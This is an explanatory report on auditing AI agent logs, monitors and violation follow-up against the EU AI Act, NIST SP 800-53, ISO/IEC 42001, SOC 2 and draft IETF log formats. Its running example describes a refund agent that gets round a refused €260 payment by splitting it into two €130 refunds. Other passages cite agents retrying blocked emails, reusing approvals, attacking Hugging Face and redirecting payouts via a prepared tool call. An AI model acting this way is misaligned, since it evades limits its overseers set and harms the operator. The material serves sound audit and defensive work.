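# Auditing the logs and monitoring of LLM agents: unapproved tool calls, behaviour drift and the follow-up of violations

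## What an audit of agent logs has to establish

An audit of agent logs examines whether an organisation knows what its AI agents do and whether it acts on what it finds. Organisations that use agents usually store records of the agents' actions and run software that flags possible violations. The auditor checks that the organisation has written down what its agents may do, that the records are complete and unaltered, that the software flags violations, and that staff then find and remove the cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in general as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance based on that evidence that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

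### Agents, tool calls and logs

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools over several steps. A tool call is one request to a tool, with its arguments and the result it returns. Some agents run from start to finish with no user present, while others act for a user whose identity and intent are passed along with the task. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes this distinction in its definition of an agent.

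This invented example is used throughout. An online retailer runs an agent that answers customers' complaints. Its four tools let it look up orders, search the returns policy, issue refunds and send email. If refunds on one order total more than €200, a supervisor must approve them before payment. A customer writes that a €260 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, searches the policy and calls the refund tool for €260. The tool rejects the call because it finds no approval. The agent then calls the refund tool twice more, for €130 each time, and both payments go through. It emails the customer that the money is on its way.

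The audit log of this task is the record of those six tool calls and any approvals and policy decisions, kept so that someone else can check them later. A monitor is a rule, statistical test or model that reads such records, or the live actions, and flags some of them. An alert is a flag that somebody is supposed to assess.

An agent's log has to record more than an ordinary application log. A conventional refund program follows steps that programmers wrote, so an engineer who reads "refund issued, €130" can work out the preceding steps from the source code. An agent's steps are not in its source code, because the model's output determines them at run time, so the log has to record the sequence of steps. *$A^2E$* (2026) describes an auditing engine for agents that records this sequence as spans, a format from the open-source OpenTelemetry project. Each span covers one operation, with a start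 time, an end time, a status and some context, and links between parent and child spans show which operation led to which.

A success code is also weaker evidence for an agent than for an ordinary web service. Operators treat a web service as healthy if it returns HTTP status 200, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that this status doesn't show that an agent did the right thing. Both €130 refunds, for example, returned success. The paper adds that an out-of-date memory record at step 3 may surface as a failure only at step 18. It also warns that standard spans leave out where the agent's reasoning came from, so even a well-built trace may show what the agent did but not what it relied on.

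An audit also has to establish whether an agent tried another route after being refused. Chetan Arora, who works on software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that this should count as a red flag. He was speaking of an OpenAI agent that had met a restriction on an Australian government website. A log that keeps only successful calls would not show this pattern, and in the coffee machine example it would show only two ordinary refunds.

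Finally, a log entry may name someone other than whoever took the action. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) observe in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent can alternate between acting alone and acting for a user, and they conclude that agents need their own credentials and audit trails. Common login standards do not yet provide these. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, the usual identity field names the human user, and no standard mechanism distinguishes between several agents working under one account. If a member of the retailer's staff hands a complaint to the agent under her own login, the log may name her as the person who split the refund, even though the agent did it.

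### The chain from baseline to repair

The audit follows a violation along a chain: approved baseline, action, record, alert, disposition, investigation, repair.

The approved baseline is the written, versioned statement of which tools, arguments, data and approvals a task permits. Its wording can determine whether an action is a violation. If the retailer's baseline said only that "refunds above €200 need approval", two payments of €130 would arguably comply, but it also says "on one order", which makes them a violation. As Arora remarks, a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". The action is what happened in the payment system, whether or not any log contains it, and the record is the log entry that should correspond to it. An unapproved tool call is one outside the baseline in force at the time, even if the call fails.

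The coffee machine payments trigger an alert only if the rule adds up the payments on each order, which here total €260, instead of comparing each payment with €200. Somebody must then decide what the alert means and record the decision with its reason, author and time. This record is called the disposition. An analyst might close this alert as a goodwill payment. If she does not, an investigation establishes how the payment came to be split and whether other orders show the same pattern. A repair then removes the cause, for instance by making the refund tool add up the payments on each order.

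An example with invented rates shows how losses accumulate. Suppose 100 split refunds occur in a year. The log captures 95 of them in usable form, and the monitor flags 80% of those, which makes 76. Analysts judge 70% of the flagged cases correctly, about 53, and three quarters of these, about 40, end in a repair. No stage loses more than 30% of the cases that reach it, yet about 60 of the 100 violations are never repaired. If the log entries lacked the order number, the per-order rule could not add up the refunds and would flag no split refunds at all. Better analysts or a faster repair team could not make up for that.

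A failure late in the chain also makes the earlier steps useless. The retailer may have a precise baseline, a complete log and an accurate monitor, and still lose the money if the analyst closes every refund alert without opening the order. Early failures are harder to notice because they look like good news. The alert queue is empty when the monitor has no order numbers to work on, but also when no agent has split a refund that month, so the auditor cannot tell from the queue alone which happened.

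### Observability, monitoring and auditing

People often use observability, monitoring and auditing interchangeably, partly because all three draw on the same data. Observability is an engineer's ability to see what a running system is doing. Observability tools collect metrics, logs and traces, and those for agents add functions such as evaluation and prompt optimisation (*Agent System Operations*, 2026). Monitoring is checking for particular kinds of trouble, ideally while the agent is still acting. Auditing is judging afterwards what the evidence supports. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. The paper distinguishes auditing from auditability, the property of a system that produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit, and from accountability,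 the goal of auditing.

Nian and colleagues argue that even a good observability tool may not do the auditor's job, because a dashboard can hold every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against alteration. They accept that blocking bad actions matters a great deal, but a blocked action still needs an explanation and a human override still needs a traceable origin. The coffee machine case supports this, because the violation began when the refund tool blocked the €260 call, as it was designed to do.

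### A verdict on one refund

An auditor should be able to reach a defensible verdict on a single action. Nian and colleagues write such a verdict as five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ): the action, its context, the finding on compliance, the responsible component or chain of components, and the integrity of the evidence. The verdict for the coffee machine, assuming the retailer's log is good, is as follows.

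| Part | Auditor's question | The coffee machine refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | What happened? | Two refund calls of €130 on the same order, both paid |
| Context (c) | In what circumstances? | Same task, straight after the refund tool refused a €260 call; no request for approval |
| Compliance (ν) | Did it comply with the stated policy? | No: €260 on one order without a supervisor's approval, under the baseline in force that day |
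| Responsibility (r) | Who or what was responsible? | Payment service, refund tool, agent under its own account, customer's request; the agent chose the split |
| Integrity (σ) | How trustworthy is the evidence? | Append-only log: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link protects each one |

The last row uses a scale from Nian and colleagues in which 0 means no protection, 1 means append-only storage, 2 means entries linked by cryptographic fingerprints, and 3 means digital signatures that an outsider can verify. The retailer scores 1. The other four parts of the formula depend on integrity, the last part, because a record that someone could have rewritten proves little about the action, the context or anyone's responsibility.

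Each part can fail while the others hold. If the log omits the refused €260 call, the auditor can still add up the payments and find a violation, but cannot tell whether the agent worked around a refusal or split the sum for an innocent reason, such as the customer having paid with two cards. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent retries with altered content and a human approves the second version. If the log records only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a run with no blocked attempts from a retry designed to get past the policy.

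A missing order number does more damage, because without it the auditor cannot determine compliance at all. Checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: compliant, violated or undecidable. The refund rule needs the order number, the amounts, the approval and the times. If a required field is missing from every step that could supply it, the rule is undecidable, however many entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this as a proposition and acknowledge that it is not a deep one. It still matters considerably in practice, because an auditor who counts undecidable cases as compliant will give the highest rating to the organisation with the least complete log.

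The scheme covers only structural rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields. It leaves out rules such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer". The paper contains no complete audit of a deployed system, and its supporting experiments use tools that its authors built. The verdict concerns the agent's action and doesn't cover what the organisation did about an alert. To judge that, the auditor has to test the organisation's controls, and accountants have an older method for doing this.

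### Design and operating effectiveness

The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, distinguishes two tests of a control in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. A control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority run it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it actually runs as designed and the person running it has that authority and competence. The distinction also applies readily to AI agents, though the standard wasn't written for them. The retailer's per-payment rule fails on design because it could run perfectly all year and never catch a split refund. The per-order rule passes on design but could still fail in operation if a software update switched it off for three weeks, or if a trainee with no authority to approve refunds had been approving them.

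A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to assess the design of controls. The auditor follows one refund from the customer's message to the company's accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks at each important point what the procedure requires. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine proposes a rougher version that any security team could try, in which the team picks one consequential action an agent took last week and explains it using only existing records.

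Showing that a control operated effectively takes more evidence. The standard ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they usually give, from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. In the retailer's case the auditor could ask the supervisor whether she reviews large refunds, watch her do it, read the stored approvals, or use the payment data to add up the refunds on each order and compare the totals with the alerts. Inquiry alone is never enough. Re-performance here means repeating the control. Repeating the agent's task would give little evidence of whether the monitor worked in August, because the agent may take a different path the second time. Tests that span a longer period give more evidence than tests of a single week, and one deviation does not automatically make a control ineffective.

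The two tests can give very different results. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, and an auditor who read only the policies would have found little wrong, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them.

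### Who audits, and with what access

Internal auditors are the obvious candidates to do the audit. They work for the organisation but report to its board, and in principle have unrestricted access to its information. Gomez and colleagues write about companies that develop the most capable AI models, but the four types of information they list would also suit a retailer: structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, control designs), operational (staff interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, monitoring systems, code). Technical access improves the assurance but also increases the security risk, and the refund log is full of customers' personal details. An auditor who recently helped to build the refund monitor should not test it, because they would not be independent.

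If the retailer rents its agent from a software vendor, the vendor may hold much of the log. The retailer's auditors need the entries for the retailer's own tasks, including tool-call arguments and results, along with the baseline in force and the history of alerts. A summary from the vendor would not let them re-perform any checks. They may be able to use other people's work, which the PCAOB allows depending on how competent and objective those people are, with less reliance as the risk rises. It rules out work by people with little objectivity, however skilled they are, so a vendor's monitoring team that grades its own alerts would be a doubtful source.

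Outside evaluators mostly examine the developers of the underlying models. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of these developers. At the lower levels, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the evaluator could rule out material deception, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They do not cover firms that only deploy other people's models, but argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model or system.

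These evaluators want much more than a log export. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks to run the models involved in an incident, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. In practice, access can be much more limited. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their report opens with a statement on what OpenAI had redacted.

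Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds. For the refund agent, those conditions would include the model version, the four tools and their permissions, the €200 threshold and the monitor's rule. If the retailer gives the agent a fifth tool, such as one that issues gift vouchers, the finding on refunds no longer covers every way the agent can give money back.

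## What laws and standards require

An auditor compares what she finds with a criterion, a written rule for what should have happened. For the split refund, the criterion is the retailer's own limit of €200 per order. Laws and standards supply criteria for whether a log has to exist, how long the organisation keeps it, who reads it and what follows a violation. The EU's AI Act is law, but its logging rules cover only some agents and do not apply yet. NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls, is binding for federal agencies and optional for most companies. Two proposed log formats for agents are not binding.

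### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides the logging duties for "high-risk" AI systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the retailer rents its refund agent, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer; if the retailer builds the agent itself, it is both. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the rules apply to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established.

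Article 6 of the EU AI Act applies the same high-risk test to agents as to other AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I (medical devices, for example) and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and justice.

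The refund agent falls outside both annexes. It would be covered if the retailer used it to rank job applicants or to judge whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. A retailer that repurposed a vendor's agent in this way would itself become the provider under Article 25. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would then oblige the original vendor to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the auditor should look for such a clause in the contract.

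Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III uses that pose no significant risk, such as a narrow procedural task. An agent that only files job applications by date might qualify, but a system that profiles people never does. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it markets the system, and the authorities can ask for the document. The auditor should ask for it too, because if the system is wrongly classified as exempt, the audit plan will leave out every duty described below.

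### When the duties start

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the application of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 6, 12, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were late.

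Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act cover monitoring and serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone their chapter, Chapter IX, so formally they have applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But they bind providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines that class, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so arguably they bind no one before then. A careful provider will have its procedures ready anyway, but an auditor who reported a breach of Article 72 in 2026 would have a weak case.

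If a provider lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the relevant start date, further units of the same type and model are also exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. An applicant-ranking agent that went into service in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. If it is intended for use by a public authority, however, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents rarely stay unchanged for long, and the Omnibus does not settle whether a new underlying model or an additional tool counts as a significant design change, so the auditor needs a dated record of every such change.

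### Recording and retention

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The page *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the text with the new start dates.

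Article 12 prescribes specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The logs of these systems must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not explicitly require logs to include tool-call arguments, refused calls or approvals, or require entries to be protected against alteration. An auditor criticising a missing order number under Article 12 therefore has to argue from the purpose of logging that, without the number, nobody can monitor whether the agent stays within a limit per order.

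Some authors read much more into Article 12 of the EU AI Act than it states. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy the article where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, treats detecting drift as a way to meet the part of Article 12 on monitoring after sale. Both are sensible advice, and the second is a fair reading of what that monitoring is for, but neither is law. An auditor who adopts one should label it as her interpretation.

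Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Each duty covers only the logs that the party controls. If the vendor stores the tool calls and the retailer stores the approvals, each has to keep its own logs, and neither article requires anyone to combine them.

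A six-month retention period is short for an annual audit. If an auditor arrives in January 2029 to examine 2028, and the organisation has deleted each entry as soon as it was six months old, she will have no logs from before July 2028 and can test how the control operated only in the second half of the year. The organisation may have complied fully with the retention rule, so the remedy is to agree on a longer period beforehand or to take samples during the year.

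### Monitoring and serious incidents

The deployer's main duty under Article 26 is to use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor its operation on that basis. Those instructions in effect form part of the approved baseline. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

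Article 72 requires the provider to run its own monitoring system. The provider must actively collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template for this plan and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. An auditor can test whether the plan exists and whether the provider follows it, but Article 72 does not require a recorded decision on each alert.

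Follow-up becomes an explicit duty after a serious incident. European Commission (2025) draft guidance starts from the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The €260 coffee machine falls far below this threshold.

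An applicant-ranking agent could cause a serious incident by unlawfully rejecting older candidates. Suppose the retailer deploying it realises this on 1 March 2028. The retailer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Under the Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from the day it learns of the incident or, in some cases, the day the deployer does. In this case the deadline is 16 March. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

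Because of these deadlines, the time at which someone decided how to handle an alert is important evidence. If an analyst had opened the alert on 3 February and closed it as harmless, the auditor would have to ask what the organisation knew on that date, and a log that holds only the final decision would not show this.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before informing the authorities, so a quick repair that destroys evidence can break the rules. Article 20 separately requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not conform to the Act, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

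If the same company or group of companies develops both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model, its incident reports generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order the company to give access to its system, explain it and retain the data needed to assess compliance. Some product-related systems and some in sensitive public sectors remain under national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. The European Commission guidance does not cover this duty.

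None of these high-risk duties apply to the refund agent, but other EU law does. If the agent emails one customer's order history to another, the retailer has a personal-data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 33 requires the retailer to document the facts, effects and remedial action for every breach. The retailer must also notify the authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely. Article 33 already applies, but it requires proof of follow-up only for personal-data breaches.

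### General control standards

US federal agencies must apply NIST SP 800-53, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to their information systems. Contractors often agree to follow it in their contracts, and anyone else may adopt it. In its audit family, control AU-2 requires an organization to decide which events to log. AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. A refund entry could meet AU-3 and still lack the order number, in which case an auditor could not tell whether the refund followed the retailer's rule.

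The catalogue is stronger on what happens afterwards. AU-6 requires staff to review records for inappropriate or unusual activity and report their findings to named roles. SI-4 covers system monitoring, IR-4 covers handling incidents from detection to recovery, and IR-5 covers tracking and documenting them. CA-5 requires a plan of action that tracks the repair of known weaknesses.

Many of these controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-6, for example, lets the organisation decide how often to review its logs. If the retailer writes "weekly", the auditor can look for 52 reviews a year, each with a record of the findings and who received them. If it has not filled in the blank, she has found a fault in the design before looking at any log entries.

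NIST can adapt the catalogue through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular technology or use. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. An overlay could specify details that AU-3 covers only in general terms, such as the arguments of a tool call. An overlay becomes an audit criterion for a private company only when the company adopts it or promises a customer that it will follow it.

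ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a certification body can audit against it. Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to keep event logs at least while an AI system is in use, and to decide at which other stages of its life to keep them. It does not specify which fields the logs must contain. Control A.6.2.6 covers monitoring in operation. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability, so the auditor should read that statement first.

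The most useful rule for follow-up is clause 10.2, which is outside the part on logging. It covers nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement. The organisation must correct the failure, consider whether to remove its cause, check that the correction worked and keep evidence of these steps. For the coffee machine, the evidence would be a record of why the refund tool accepted two payments and a test showing that it no longer does. However, the clause has no effect if an analyst closes the alert as a goodwill payment, because no nonconformity is then recorded.

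SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a service company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. No general law requires it, but business customers often do. Under the criteria, the company should monitor its systems for anomalies and analyse them (CC7.2), evaluate security events (CC7.3) and respond to incidents under a defined programme (CC7.4). A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period. The retailer should ask its agent vendor for a Type 2 report and check that the system description includes the agent. The criteria concern security incidents, so the vendor's controls may miss a split refund if the vendor classes it as a customer-service matter.

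Illinois SB 315 concerns annual audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so it provides no criterion for auditing a retailer's refund log. The retailer could still use the results of such an audit to decide how far to rely on the model underneath its agent.

### Two draft formats for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that specifies each field, which none of these criteria does. Each record has twelve mandatory fields, among them the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, plus a cryptographic fingerprint of the preceding record. One field shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The format requires a refusal to be logged before execution, because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that a check blocked the action. For high-risk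 systems, any action that moves money needs one record of the authorisation and another of the result.

This would preserve the refused €260 call, but the draft's privacy rules forbid raw inputs and outputs in the audit record. They also replace a tool call's arguments with a fingerprint, which can confirm that a separately stored copy is genuine but does not reveal the order number. The draft allows a second store for the raw data, linked by record number. If the retailer deletes that store early, the audit record still meets the format, but an auditor can no longer tell whether the agent followed the refund rule.

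Sharif presents the format as an answer to the AI Act, but the draft misdescribes the Act in places. The adopted Article 12(2) sets out only the three purposes described above. It does not require logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, although Sharif writes that it does. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a sentence of that kind, but the legislators dropped it. A log in another format can therefore comply with Article 12, and adopting this format does not by itself prove compliance.

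The draft's compliance checklist has further errors. It presents the minimum fields for remote biometric identification as general requirements, places the six-month retention rule in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and cites an Article 12(4) that does not exist. The revision of 19 August 2026 still gives August 2026 as the start date, although the Omnibus had changed it more than three weeks earlier. An auditor can use the fields but should not treat the checklist as evidence of legal compliance. The draft's mapping to other standards also needs checking, because it links the format to SOC 2's monitoring criterion but not to CC7.3 or CC7.4, which cover evaluation and response, and it omits ISO/IEC 42001's control on event logs.

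*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design in which the user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, linked by a shared identifier. The recording service is logically separate from the agent, because an agent's own account of its actions cannot settle a dispute with a third party. For the coffee machine, the payment service would record the two refunds as it received them, whatever the agent reported.

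Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose four record types, which cover interactions with people, actions, delegations of authority, and changes in permission over time. The last type would let an auditor reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at the time of the second €130 payment. They have the auditor compare recorded behaviour with the user's intent and the authorisation then in force. They propose no record type for an alert or how it was handled.

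Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapse after six months unless renewed. The IETF's tracker lists the March version of Sharif's draft as an individual document, with no publication stream and no responsible area director. The "Standards Track" label on its first page is the status the author intends. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft is also an individual document and is intended only for informational status. The IETF has endorsed neither draft, so a vendor that cites either one to advertise compliance with an "IETF standard" is wrong.

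### Where proof of follow-up is missing

The laws and standards leave a gap between monitoring and investigation because they do not require a recorded decision on every alert. The AI Act requires logs and monitoring, but it requires an investigation mainly after a serious incident. The general standards go further on incidents and corrections, but most companies can choose whether to adopt them, and their procedures apply to a violation only after someone has judged the alert correctly. An organisation that wants proof for every alert must write its own rule requiring staff to record what they decided about each one and link that record to any investigation and repair. The auditor can then audit the organisation against that rule.

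| Criterion | Force | Baseline | Record | Alert | Disposition | Investigation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider's instructions for use | Required; kept at least six months | Deployer must monitor | No explicit rule | Deployer must suspend use if it sees a risk |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Law for high-risk systems; formally since August 2026 | Requirements of the Act | Performance data | Provider must analyse the data | No explicit rule | Required for serious incidents |
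| GDPR, Article 33 | Law, already in force | Data-protection rules | Every personal-data breach | No explicit rule | Assessment of risk to people | Remedial action documented |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies | Organisation's own policies | Required | Regular review | Findings reported to named roles | Incidents documented, repairs tracked |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; certifiable | Organisation's own policies | Required during use, unless justifiably excluded | Monitoring in operation | No rule for each alert | Required for nonconformities, with evidence |
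| SOC 2 | Usually contractual | Company's commitments to customers | No fixed format | Anomalies monitored | Anomalies analysed, events evaluated | Required for security incidents |
| Sharif | Individual draft | Tools enabled at session start (recommended) | Twelve mandatory fields | Broken record chains | None | None |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft | Permissions over time | Four record types | None | None | None |

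## Defining which actions are approved

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to the refund agent, so the auditor has to rely on the retailer's own written rules. If there are none, she cannot classify any tool call as unapproved. A log entry may show that the agent paid €130 on an order at 14:06, but she needs a document outside the log to determine whether the payment was allowed.

*SudoBench* is a set of 135 paired test scenarios for agents in an invented consulting business. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, and only the authorisation differs, so the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other. Someone who saw only the request and the action could not tell whether the agent had acted correctly. Arora warned in The Indian Express that many companies' dashboards will end up checking agents against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

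### What the auditor asks for

The auditor first asks for an inventory of the organisation's agents, each with a named owner. She checks it against records that other people keep, such as the list of software accounts and the bills from model providers, because an agent missing from the inventory almost certainly has no baseline. She then asks for each agent's baseline and the history of changes to each part of it. The retailer's baseline might look like this.

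| Part | Entry for the refund agent | Last change and approver |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | 2 March 2026, operations director |
| Purpose | Settle complaints about orders; refund only faulty, missing or returned goods | 2 March 2026, operations director |
| Tools | Order lookup, policy search, refund, email | 2 March 2026, operations director |
| Limits on arguments | Refund no more than the price paid; email only the address that sent the complaint | 2 March 2026, operations director |
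| Data scope | Orders of the customer who complained, read-only | 2 March 2026, data protection officer |
| Approval rule | Supervisor approves before refunds on one order exceed €200 in total | 11 May 2026, finance director |

The auditor needs the old versions of the rules as well as the current one. If the refund limit was €300 until 11 May, a €260 refund in April complied, even if the limit is now lower.

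The auditor also checks where each rule is enforced. Some rules exist only in the model's instructions, which the model can ignore. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. A rule without a control is still part of the baseline, and breaking it is a violation, but the auditor should report the missing control as a design fault.

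### Tool, argument, sequence and purpose

A baseline can limit an agent at four levels. Tool-level rules set which tools the agent may call, and argument-level rules set which values it may put in a call, such as the amount or the recipient. Sequence-level rules cover the order of calls and their combined effect. Purpose-level rules cover what the agent uses a tool for.

The second €130 refund for the coffee machine passes at the first two levels, since the refund tool is on the list and €130 is less than the customer paid. It fails at the sequence level because it brings the total on the order to €260 without approval. Other refunds fail only because of their purpose. An example would be if a customer posted a bad review of a kettle that works, and the agent refunded €40 in return for the customer removing the review. The tool, amount and total would all be acceptable, but the retailer allows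 refunds only for faulty, missing or returned goods.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the sequence problem "semantic privilege escalation". Each call is authorised, but the combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise, and access controls that evaluate calls one at a time cannot detect it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. The auditor should therefore read the tool lists of different agents side by side. If a second agent at the retailer could record supervisor approvals, the refund agent might get past the €200 limit by asking that agent to record one.

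### What three frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents on a framework, a code library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three frameworks, which found that all restrict which tools an agent can use but none checks the argument values of each call by default.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit at fixed versions. The aim was to find out whether any code compares the values in a call with a policy before the tool runs, and blocks the call if the comparison fails. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the input has the right form, and run the tool. A check of form would accept a refund of €20,000 as well as one of €20.

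LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the framework returns an error message to the model but raises no security event, so an auditor who looks for attempts to use unapproved tools only in the security events may miss these calls. Stripe's toolkit for agent payments lets developers restrict the types of action and the scope of the access key, but it forwards the amount, currency and customer as the model supplied them.

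Mellafe Zuvic also gave LangChain a prepared tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system. LangChain's default code carried out the call. ScopeGate, a checker Mellafe Zuvic designed, blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's approved list.

The study has a single author, who was also proposing a remedy. It covers only default settings in public code and does not include Stripe's remote service. Because developers can also add their own checks, the study cannot show how many working agents lack argument checks. The retailer's refund tool has one, since it refused the €260 call. The finding gives the auditor a reason to ask for the code that enforces each argument rule instead of assuming that the framework does it.

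Even ScopeGate would have let the split refund through, because it compares each payment with the ceiling separately.

### Three refund rules in machine-checkable form

To test thousands of refunds, the auditor needs rules that a program can apply to the log. Three of the retailer's rules could take this form.

| Rule in words | Test on the log | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Email only the person who complained | For every email call, the recipient equals the sender of the complaint | Recipient, sender of the complaint |
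| Look up an order before refunding it | For every refund, the same task contains an earlier successful lookup with the same order number | Task, order number, outcome, time |
| A supervisor approves before refunds on one order exceed €200 | For every paid refund, let T be the sum of paid refunds on that order so far, including this one; if T > €200, an earlier supervisor approval covers that order and an amount of at least T | Order number, amount, outcome, time; for approvals, order number, amount, approver's role and time |

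In the coffee machine case, the agent complied with the first two rules but violated the third. Its first payment complied, with T = €130, but its second brought T to €260 without approval.

Requiring the approval to cover at least T prevents one approval from being used for several refunds. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can use an approval more than once. If a supervisor approves €260 and the agent pays it twice, T reaches €520 and the second payment fails the test.

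Writing a rule this precisely also forces the retailer to settle questions that the sentence left open, such as whether T includes refunds that staff made by hand. Small errors in the code also matter. An early version of ScopeGate let through an amount recorded as "not a number", a value that computers use for invalid results, because any test of whether that value is greater than a ceiling returns false.

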